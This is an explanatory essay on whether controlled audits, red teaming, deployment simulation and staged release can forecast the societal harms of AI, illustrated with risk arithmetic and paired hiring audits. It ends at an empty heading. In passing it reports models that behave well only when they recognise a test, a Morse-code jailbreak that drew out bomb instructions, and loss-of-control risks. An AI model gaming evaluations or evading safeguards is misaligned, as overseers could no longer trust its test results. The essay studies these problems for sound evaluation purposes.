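# Can audits and simulation estimate the societal risks of AI before deployment?

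## What it means to estimate a social harm before release

Before AI companies release a new model, their staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, ask it many questions, try to provoke bad answers, score the replies and publish some of the results. A pre-deployment test is any measurement of a system made before its intended users have it. Most of these tests measure the model itself, such as how often it refuses a dangerous request or how well it writes code, but regulators and the public tend to want to know what will happen to people once millions of them use the system. Societal risk is the chance and size of harm to people, groups or institutions from a system's use at scale, compared with a world without it.

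Forty-two delegates from universities, companies and governments drew up twelve questions about AI at the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), held from 4 to 6 December 2023, according to the Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). The organisers add in *The SCAI Questions* (2023) that the list does not necessarily represent the views of any one participant. The last item, *SCAI Question 12*, concerns methods of safety evaluation, including whether controlled auditing and simulation can effectively estimate societal risks and, if so, what standards and obligations should govern testing before deployment. It also covers the contexts in which developers should face adversarial testing, and how often.

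The delegates complained that purely technical performance tests cannot measure or correctly attribute an increase in harm over the "pre-AI-system status quo". Developers relied on simple metrics such as the diversity of a dataset, while the delegates were concerned about damage to economic or democratic resilience and gradual effects such as rising loneliness. They wanted a data-driven baseline from before deployment and a check for any increase in harm afterwards.

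The complaint still largely holds. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Each got a score from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on each of seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap comes from the method, since the researchers searched for outside papers on these topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. Still, 0.77 is low, because a score of 1 means a vague mention without details. One company interviewee explained that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The study also covered only impacts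 that an evaluator can assess without knowing how people will use the model. It excluded effects on trust, inequality and the like because those depend on deployment.

### The kinds of test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, uses "audit" for any formal review of a system's performance and impacts, or of an organisation's compliance with rules. A controlled audit is narrower. The tester changes one input or condition, such as the name on a job application, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs.

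Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a search for inputs that make a system fail. Red teams can adapt their tests to the system, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of standard tasks.

Simulation can mean having an unreleased model write the next reply in past user conversations (deployment simulation). It can also mean telling a language model to act as a person using the system, or modeling many interacting agents to study effects on a population. In a human trial, researchers give the system to real people and observe them, ideally alongside a comparison group without it.

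### From a test result to a harm

For harms that befall people one at a time, the estimate is a product:

expected cases of harm = number of exposures × chance of the behaviour in that context × chance that the behaviour hurts someone

An exposure is an occasion when the behaviour could occur. If some injuries are worse than others, the estimate also includes a factor for severity.

Risk analysts in other industries have long worked this way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to AI by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the resulting harm. A model's score on a test of dangerous skills belongs near the start of this chain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes capability scores as proxies for hazard rather than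 measures of real-world risk, because they omit factors such as the deployment environment and what attackers actually do.

The following example, in which all the figures are made up, shows how the links fit together. Suppose a company is about to release a general chatbot that might wrongly tell people they can safely stop taking a prescribed drug.

| Link | Invented figure | What could supply it |
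|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 20 million | usage records of an earlier product |
| Share in which someone asks about stopping a drug they need | 1 in 1,000 | the same records |
| Chance that the reply wrongly approves | 2% | a test of the model |
| Chance that a wrong reply leads to illness | 5% | human trials, medical data |

The first two rows give 20,000 exposures a month. At 2%, the chatbot gives 400 wrong replies, and at 5% those replies make 20 people ill. (Assume, to keep the sum short, that nobody who gets a correct reply stops the drug.)

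A test of the model measures only one figure in the table, the 2%. That figure holds only if the test prompts resemble what worried patients type, which may come several exchanges into a conversation about something else. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single-turn exchanges. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

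Most of the uncertainty can easily come from the links outside the test. Suppose careful testing puts the rate of wrong replies between 1.5% and 2.5%, but nobody knows whether the chance of illness after a wrong reply is nearer 1% or 20%. The estimate then runs from 3 people a month to 100. Even a perfect test that showed the rate was exactly 2% would narrow the range only to between 4 and 80. Past a certain point, more testing of the model barely improves the estimate, and the money would do more good in a study of how patients respond to advice.

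Yu and colleagues did a similar calculation with real figures. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. They multiplied each failure rate by how common such requests are in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and estimated about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate, a wider gap than the one between the failure rates alone.

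In a second exercise, they tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because the researchers put its share of the platform market at 59%, compared with 3% for the Anthropic model. The burden is an index for setting priorities, and Yu and colleagues are clear that it does not count injured people. But it shows that models with identical test results can carry very different societal risks.

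Their third case, the yearly cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo, shows how widely such a product can vary. They multiplied a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of adversarial queries (about 1%), the share of infringements that reach litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000, but a larger platform or higher damages would raise it by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The 1% is also a proxy, since it includes every query that looks like an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, whether or not it concerns copyright.

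Multiplication assumes that each exposure is separate from the others, but some harms arise only because many people use the same system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger and colleagues, accounts for this by dividing evaluation into three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its systemic impact. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), summarising the scheme, gives political polarisation and changes in trust in public media as examples of systemic impact. On a smaller scale, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT made individual people's stories more creative but reduced the diversity of the stories as a group. Grading each story separately would have missed that loss of diversity.

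It is debatable how serious such effects are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants seem to standardise the style and details of code, while programmers' broader approaches remain diverse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the best-known objection to having every decision-maker use one algorithm, which is that it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. Whatever the size of these effects, the simple product seems to miss them. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

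There is also no agreed method for estimating the harms that do fit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the phrase should mean. Nuclear engineers have had such methods since the 1970s, but they can specify in advance the ways a reactor can fail, which nobody can yet do for a system that people use for almost anything.

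### Four levels of forecast

"Estimating a risk" can mean more or less ambitious things, and a good deal of disagreement about testing comes from people having different ones in mind. A forecast can succeed at four levels:

1. It names the harm. Before release, somebody writes down that the chatbot may approve of stopping a necessary drug.
2. It gives the direction: wrong approvals will be more common, or less common, than with the previous model.
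3. It gives the rate, here 2% of the conversations in which the question comes up.
4. It gives the damage, here 20 people ill each month.

The first three follow the measures that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, apply to OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' misbehaviour. After release, they check whether their list missed an important class of misbehaviour, whether they predicted the direction of change correctly, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. They call accuracy about rates the most ambitious of these measures. They don't measure damage, probably because a developer can run the same automated grader on conversations before and after release, but the grader can't tell from a transcript whether the user later fell ill.

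An accurate forecast at one level does not guarantee an accurate forecast at the next. Suppose the next version of the invented chatbot halves the rate of wrong replies to 1%, while use triples. A forecaster who predicted a lower error rate would be right, but the number of people who fall ill each month would rise from 20 to 30.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts the outcome it stands in for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. It differs from stability, since a test can return the same score every time and still fail to forecast the outcome. To measure predictive validity, researchers need to compare scores from before release with outcomes after release across a set of systems.

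Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint that is quick to observe, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AI tests to surrogate endpoints, which support claims about the real outcome only if they predict it in the population concerned. Kaur sets three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those that users will supply, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model, not that it has learned to pass the test.

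Bengio and colleagues write that pre-deployment tests often fail to predict behaviour in the real world, which they call an "evaluation gap". They cite a study of language models that were trained further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. This is strong evidence against using those particular benchmarks to judge safety, but weaker evidence against testing in general, because a test built around warm-sounding conversations might well have caught the problem.

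Developers and researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes that the scores are supposed to represent, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026). For some harms, they can't. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests for the danger that AI systems escape human control, but does not compare them with a validated standard because none exists. Murray and colleagues face a similar problem because data on harms directly linked to AI are scarce. Researchers can therefore establish predictive validity for common behaviours that show up in transcripts, but for slow or rare harms it remains mostly an assumption for now.

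### The baseline

Some of the 20 people in the invented example would have stopped their medicine anyway, on a friend's advice or after a careless web search. If 12 of the same 20,000 people would have fallen ill without the chatbot, it adds 8 cases a month. If 35 would have, it prevents 15, with the same 2% failure rate. As the Singapore delegates pointed out, whether the system does harm or good overall depends on how many people would have fallen ill without it, which no test of the model measures.

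Researchers can estimate a system's effect by comparing outcomes with and without it. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then add any increase from the model's help. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the product of a follow-up conference, describes "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with the system and without it. It also ranks forecasting societal impacts among the most central goals of risk assessment, and calls it very challenging. For slow social change, the 2023 delegates suggested recording baseline social characteristics, for instance with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. But loneliness, for example, rises and falls for many reasons, so a change after release is weak evidence of the system's effect unless researchers can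 also follow similar people who did not have the system.

People who have not been exposed to AI are becoming harder to find. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in many countries researchers can no longer observe a society without AI. Some companies have turned to "marginal risk", the amount by which a new model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible basis for deciding on a single release, since withholding one model does not remove the others. But the baseline resets with each release. If every release made some harm 5% more common than the release before, each change would look minor, but after ten releases the harm would be 63% more common than at the start.

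## Three views of what testing before release can show

Nearly everyone who works on AI testing agrees that it catches some problems early, but they disagree about how much a good result proves. Some think realistic tests can forecast harm well enough for a company or a regulator to decide on a release. Others think harm depends so much on who uses a system, and for what, that it shows only once people use it. A third group would treat the release itself as a trial, starting with a few users and adding more as evidence comes in. The views overlap, and some researchers have argued for more than one.

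### Deciding on release by testing

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue that release decisions should rest on tests. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political upheaval. To guard against such harms, testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a weapon, and whether it is inclined to.

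Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. A full estimate of societal risk needs figures that nobody has, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how many will succeed. Assuming the worst case removes the need for those figures, so the tester only has to find out whether the model has the ability, which a laboratory can hope to do. The rule produces false alarms, because a model can fail the test even if nobody would ever have misused it. That seems acceptable for harms this large, particularly as the developer could still release a model that fails, with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

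For the same reason, they don't want to leave safety to rules for particular uses. Dangerous abilities "could pose risks even in seemingly low-risk domains", so a model that can write malware is a hazard even if its developer markets it for homework help.

In their scheme, developers test smaller models before training to forecast how the planned model will turn out. They then test the model itself at intervals during training and pause if the results are bad enough. They avoid promising customers a release date so that they can pause. Before release, outside auditors study the model, perhaps for a minimum period set by law, and the results "inform (or bind)" the decision whether to release it. Eventually, a developer might need a regulator's approval even to begin a risky training run.

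Shevlane and colleagues compare this with food, drugs, airliners and cars, where regulators already depend on tests of the product; of these, drugs are the most demanding comparison. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) raises the question of why people who would insist on a decade of trials for a new cancer drug let Apple sell the iPhone without any. The argument for requiring approval is about who bears the burden of proof. If a company may sell a product until someone shows that it is harmful, uncertainty about its safety benefits the company, and the proof comes from harm people have already suffered. Requiring the company to show first that the product is acceptably safe makes that uncertainty count in the public's favour. Without such a requirement, companies also have reason to test too little. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI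 Systems in the Wild*, describe a race in which developers put quick deployment ahead of careful evaluation.

The drug comparison has weak points. A drug treats a particular condition at a particular dose, so a trial can closely resemble its later use, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. Drug regulators also rely on trials in people, so the comparison supports human trials of AI as much as laboratory tests. And a powerful model could do harm long before it is sold, because its developer can use it inside the company, whereas a drug harms nobody until somebody takes it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposed rules "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". Shevlane and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling for tests during training and before internal use.

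Perhaps the best argument for relying on tests is that a developer can put a forecast on record and let others score it, which is impossible with a bare assurance that a model is safe. OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). One accurate forecast might be luck, but a long run of them would give a regulator a reason to trust the next, even if nobody could fully explain why the method worked. The regulator could also use the misses to decide how large a margin of safety to leave.

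Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge several limits to testing. They leave out "structural risks", which depend on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them. This excludes much of what worried the Singapore delegates, such as loneliness. Testers can also miss abilities. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its performance considerably. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, and a developer may train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that developers widen access gradually even after good results.

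### Harm that shows only in use

The doubt about forecasting predates chatbots. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University observed that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what the effects are and be able to change the technology. They can rarely do both at once. While a technology is young, they can change it easily but don't know what to change, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

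Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but the car is very hard to change because so many other technologies have developed around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, since by then groups with an interest in the technology's survival will resist control.

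Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. A roulette player knows the possible outcomes and their odds, but someone who introduces a new technology cannot even list the outcomes, a condition he called ignorance. Multiplying exposures by failure rates cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. Croy replies that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1990 nobody could predict every effect of electric cars on society, but people could foresee far more than anyone could about the car in 1908. A new version of a familiar chatbot is arguably closer to the electric car, because its developer has years of conversations to learn from. AI agents that act on their own in unfamiliar settings may be closer to the car in 1908.

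In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt tests of models for a more specific reason, which is that a model often lacks the facts that separate harmless use from harmful use. A phishing email tries to get its reader to open a malicious link or attachment, but its text may be only a note about an urgent deadline. The model never sees the malicious web page, so a model that reliably refused to help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. Likewise, a model that refused to state falsehoods would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They argue that asking a red team whether anyone can misuse a model is pointless because "the answer is always yes". They would rather have red teams find out what new abilities attackers have gained, so that the makers of email filters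 and other defences have time to prepare.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger and colleagues, turned the point about context into a research programme. Two of them, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, had also co-written the paper by Shevlane and colleagues five months earlier. The programme draws on safety engineering, where engineers used to test each component of a plant and judge the whole by the sum of the results. That stopped working once people and software could interact in too many ways.

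Their three layers of evaluation add the missing context step by step. For misinformation, a test at the capability layer shows whether a model tends to get facts wrong. At the human interaction layer, researchers study people using the model, because whether its errors mislead anyone depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels its output as synthetic. The systemic impact layer covers whether false beliefs then spread and erode trust, which depends on such things as fact-checkers and habits of sharing news. The developer is best placed to test capability, the maker of an application to study its users, and governments and other outsiders to study society.

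In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) extends the argument to systems that remember their users. An ordinary recommendation system chooses from a fixed list, so an auditor can feed it test profiles and record what it picks. A personalised chatbot has no such list, and its tone and assumptions change as it learns about someone. Cha argues that auditors wrongly assume that they can specify harm outside real interaction, that members of a demographic group find the same things harmful, and that harm stays the same over time. For example, a user might at first enjoy suggestions of food from their own culture and later find them stereotyped.

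Cha's position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its objections look easier to address than others. A tester could account for memory by giving the model a long history before asking questions. It is harder to see what test could catch a reply that becomes offensive only because the user has changed.

None of these writers would abolish testing before release. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children. They also think it makes sense to study the model when people rely on flawed medical or legal advice, though they leave that problem aside. The invented chatbot that wrongly approves of stopping a prescribed drug would be an example of such advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that "blanket statements excluding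 one or the other are not helpful". Weidinger and colleagues accept that forecasts and comparable technologies can give a first idea of systemic effects. Cha accepts that audits expose biases in models without memory.

Evidence from use also needs interpretation. Vadlamani and colleagues, who believe that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, because its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Data from real cases could not settle the dispute because the two sides had not agreed on which measure of fairness to use.

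### Release as a trial that widens in steps

Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma was to favour decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected easily. The philosopher van de Poel builds on this in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not. He argues that releasing such a technology is an experiment on society, because unforeseen effects are likely however carefully anyone looks ahead. Developers and governments can only choose whether to run the experiment deliberately, which would mean starting in a limited part of society, watching for effects and changing the technology in response.

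Van de Poel criticizes the usual alternatives. Regulators who act only on what scientists can prove will overlook effects not yet proved. Those who act on alarming scenarios may pick the wrong ones. His example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume the planet, which drew attention away from more likely problems with nanotechnology. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, suggests that worries about superintelligence might be another example. Many AI researchers would disagree. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

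In the Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues explicitly compare field tests of AI to clinical drug trials. Both may start under limited, controlled conditions and gradually expand into ordinary life, exposing new risks and side effects. Mollen adds that such research reveals things no benchmark can, because success often depends on the institution as much as the model. For example, a school that tries out a chatbot for lesson planning, as New York City's public schools have done, can find out what rules its teachers need.

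Releasing a system in small steps limits harm even if the forecast is wrong. The invented chatbot would make 20 people ill each month across 20 million conversations. Suppose the company gives it to only 1% of users for the first month. Those users would have 200,000 conversations, 200 of them about stopping a necessary drug. Four would get a wrong reply, and the expected number of illnesses would be 0.2, or one every five months. If the company had underestimated the danger tenfold, the expected number for the month would be 2, compared with 200 under a full release.

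But the same numbers show how little a company can learn from a small trial. Reviewers who read the 200 relevant conversations would probably find the wrong replies, but the company would most likely see no illnesses and could easily take that as good news. To learn about the illnesses, it would have to widen the release, follow users for longer or recruit people who are thinking of stopping a drug. To choose among these, it would need some idea of the harm in advance. Croy made a similar objection to Collingridge, arguing that flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell how much of it to pay for without some ability to predict.

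Trials on the public also raise the question of consent. Van de Poel thinks the medical rule of asking each volunteer transfers badly to technology, because it may be impossible to identify everyone a new system affects, and asking each of them would give every individual a veto. Sometimes the information a rational person would want before agreeing does not exist. He proposes judging such experiments by the broader principles behind medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people justly. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies his framework to AI at work, where respecting autonomy is particularly difficult because employees may find it hard to refuse.

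Calling something an experiment also suggests, as *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out, that somebody can stop or adjust the technology, or that people can withdraw. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can stop or adjust it, at least until customers come to depend on it. Once a company has published a model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run the model, it cannot recall them.

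Van de Poel calls early anticipation of social effects laudable, and accepts that simulations and laboratory experiments have a place. His own approach also has limits. He notes that more than fifty years of operating experience with nuclear power is very little for judging the storage of waste over 10,000 years. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors' Overview*, give asbestos and DDT as examples of harms that appeared only after a long time. According to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, published by Oxford University Press, the idea of treating technologies as continuing social experiments has not been formally tested in an institution.

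Mollen reports that some critics think the idea stretches the word "experiment" until it means nothing. They have a point when a company simply releases a product in stages and calls it a trial. Much real-world research has no comparison group, although one is possible outside the laboratory. Van de Poel mentions the American income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, whose designers used randomised trials where they could.

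### Where they part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer.

The results of controlled comparisons may not hold once a system is in use. An auditor who changes only the name on a job application learns how the name affects the model's answer under test conditions. An employer may use a different prompt and a system with a memory, and a manager may overrule the system. Tegmark and colleagues write that the results of existing audits and benchmarks often generalise poorly to real settings. Defenders of audits can fairly reply that a comparison might get the direction of a bias right even if it gets the size wrong. The direction could be enough to decide which of two systems to release.

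Anyone who forecasts from old conversations assumes that people will make similar requests of the new model. OpenAI acknowledges that a more capable model, a new tool or a world event could change what people ask. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people adapt to the system's outputs. Croy's point about degrees applies here, since the assumption could hold well for a minor update but badly for a product that lets people do something new.

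Human trials are slow and may expose participants to harm. If language models could imitate users well, developers could study human interaction before putting anyone at risk. But a simulated user may share the habits of the model being tested and explain itself in a way that the model handles easily. Weidinger and colleagues warn that when models from the same family evaluate each other, their shared biases and blind spots can grow worse. Developers can check for this problem by comparing simulated users with real ones.

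All three positions are weak on forecasting collective effects. Shevlane and colleagues exclude structural risks, and Weidinger and colleagues offer only initial insights before release. A small trial does not help much either, because a harm that arises because most people rely on the same system will not appear when only 1% of them have it. The remaining methods are simulating whole populations and comparing AI with earlier technologies. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions about how people influence one another.

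**Can tests put a ceiling on rare harms?** Tegmark and colleagues say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They cite a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Sampling ordinary conversations is a poor way to find such failures, and OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Adversarial testers can find them, but a successful attack shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it will happen. Neither approach is enough to give a regulator an upper limit on the harm.

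**Is it tolerable to wait for evidence from real use?** Unlike the others, this question is partly about values. Tegmark and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": precautions against a new risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make precautions impossible. Waiting is easiest to defend when a harm is small at first, quick to appear and easy to reverse, as with a chatbot's rude replies. A model that helps someone build a weapon meets none of these conditions, and Shevlane and colleagues want tests before release because the first clear evidence could be thousands of deaths. Loneliness and dependence are harder to classify, since they would probably grow slowly and companies would have little commercial reason to look for them. Mollen also worries that real-world research may distribute risks and benefits unjustly, harming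 some people while others, including the company, gain from what the company learns.

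## Controlled audits that change one thing at a time

A single rejection doesn't show whether an applicant's race or sex affected the employer's decision. Applicants of different races usually differ in other ways too, such as schooling and experience. A controlled audit removes those differences by using pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. If one set of names consistently does better, the names must be the reason.

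Economists developed the method to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four résumés, two with distinctively White names such as Emily Walsh and two with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 10.1% of the applicants with White names and 6.7% of those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that they measured callbacks rather than hiring, that some employers may not have noticed the race a name suggested, and that many people find work through friends rather than advertisements.

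The method suits software even better. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the economists had to send different résumés and assign the names at random. An auditor can give a language model the same résumé under both names, because the model has no memory of the first one, and can repeat this thousands of times for little money.

### How to read a paired audit

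Suppose an auditor gives a screening tool 2,000 pairs of applications. In each pair, the first has a name typical of group A and the second a name typical of group B. The (invented) results are:

| | Second passes | Second fails |
|---|---|---|
| First passes | 600 | 60 |
| First fails | 30 | 1,310 |

The tool treats both applications alike in 1,910 pairs, which therefore contribute nothing to the gap. The gap comes from the other 90:

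gap = (60 − 30) / 2,000 = 1.5 percentage points

If the names made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the 90 would split roughly 45 to 45. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero only about once in 600 audits, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool favours group A. The size of the gap is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points, so any estimate of how many people the tool harms would vary fourfold across that range.

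Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If the same pass rates had come from 4,000 unrelated applicants, the statistic would be only about 1.0, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about three audits out of ten.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. The models read a job posting and a candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points with a test statistic of nearly 14. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Only one model dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a general trend, but it shows that an audit of one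 model can be a poor guide to its successors.

The gap can also be small even when many decisions change. If the 90 disagreements in the example had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, yet 90 applicants would still have passed under one name and failed under the other. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), although its gap was only 3 points.

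*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing the name left the facts in a summary mostly intact but sometimes altered the sentence that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. When another model made hiring judgments from the summaries, individual results shifted but no group consistently lost out, so an audit of group averages could miss the problem. An auditor could check whether such shifts are related to race by also comparing pairs of names from the same group. If the results for those pairs differ just as often, the fault is general inconsistency rather than racial bias.

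### Whether the results carry over to use

Most of this research compares simple tests with more realistic ones, not with what employers later did. Even in that comparison, the simple tests have not performed well.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether short tests of gender bias help people pick the least biased model for a realistic task. In one short test, models had to identify whom "he" refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The researchers then changed "he" to "she". A biased model is better at identifying the physician when the physician is a man. For the realistic tasks, the same models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers counted how often the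 characters were male or female and scored the results on three measures, including how closely they followed stereotypes about each job.

Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every short test. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, while a random pick would average three. This comparison covers only three models, all now old, so it doesn't prove that short tests are useless. A more serious problem is that the realistic tasks also gave conflicting results. A company choosing a model to write English exercises would have learned little from even a realistic test on bedtime stories, so there may be no general level of bias for a test to measure.

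The results of hiring audits also change with the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a plain prompt like those in earlier audits, plus an instruction not to discriminate. Four models with public weights showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the added details described Meta.

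The gaps depended on the wording of the prompt in unexpected ways. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same after they removed it. Their own prompts still did not fully match real hiring conditions, since most lacked a detailed job description and the real résumés all came from information technology.

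Some evidence suggests that an audit at least gets the direction of a bias right. Whenever realistic details produced a gap in Karvonen and Marks's tests, it favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models were mostly in the same direction.

But the direction of a model's bias can depend on the decision it is asked to make. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it was given the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The paper also cites an audit of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. An employer who knew only that a model favours women for interviews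 could easily assume, wrongly, that it would also suggest higher salaries for them.

Changing several things at once can make an audit more realistic, but it leaves unclear which change caused the result. Real résumés reveal identity through more than a name, so in the salary study Keita and colleagues also varied pronouns and descriptions, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They then repeated the test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions in both versions, and found that much of the original gap had come from the descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

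The obvious remedy is to audit the tool as the employer will use it, with the real prompt and job advertisement, and to measure the decision the employer will base on its output. This costs little more than a generic test. But a model's developer cannot complete such an audit before release, because the developer doesn't know what thousands of employers will write in their prompts.

### Automated accounts and recommender systems

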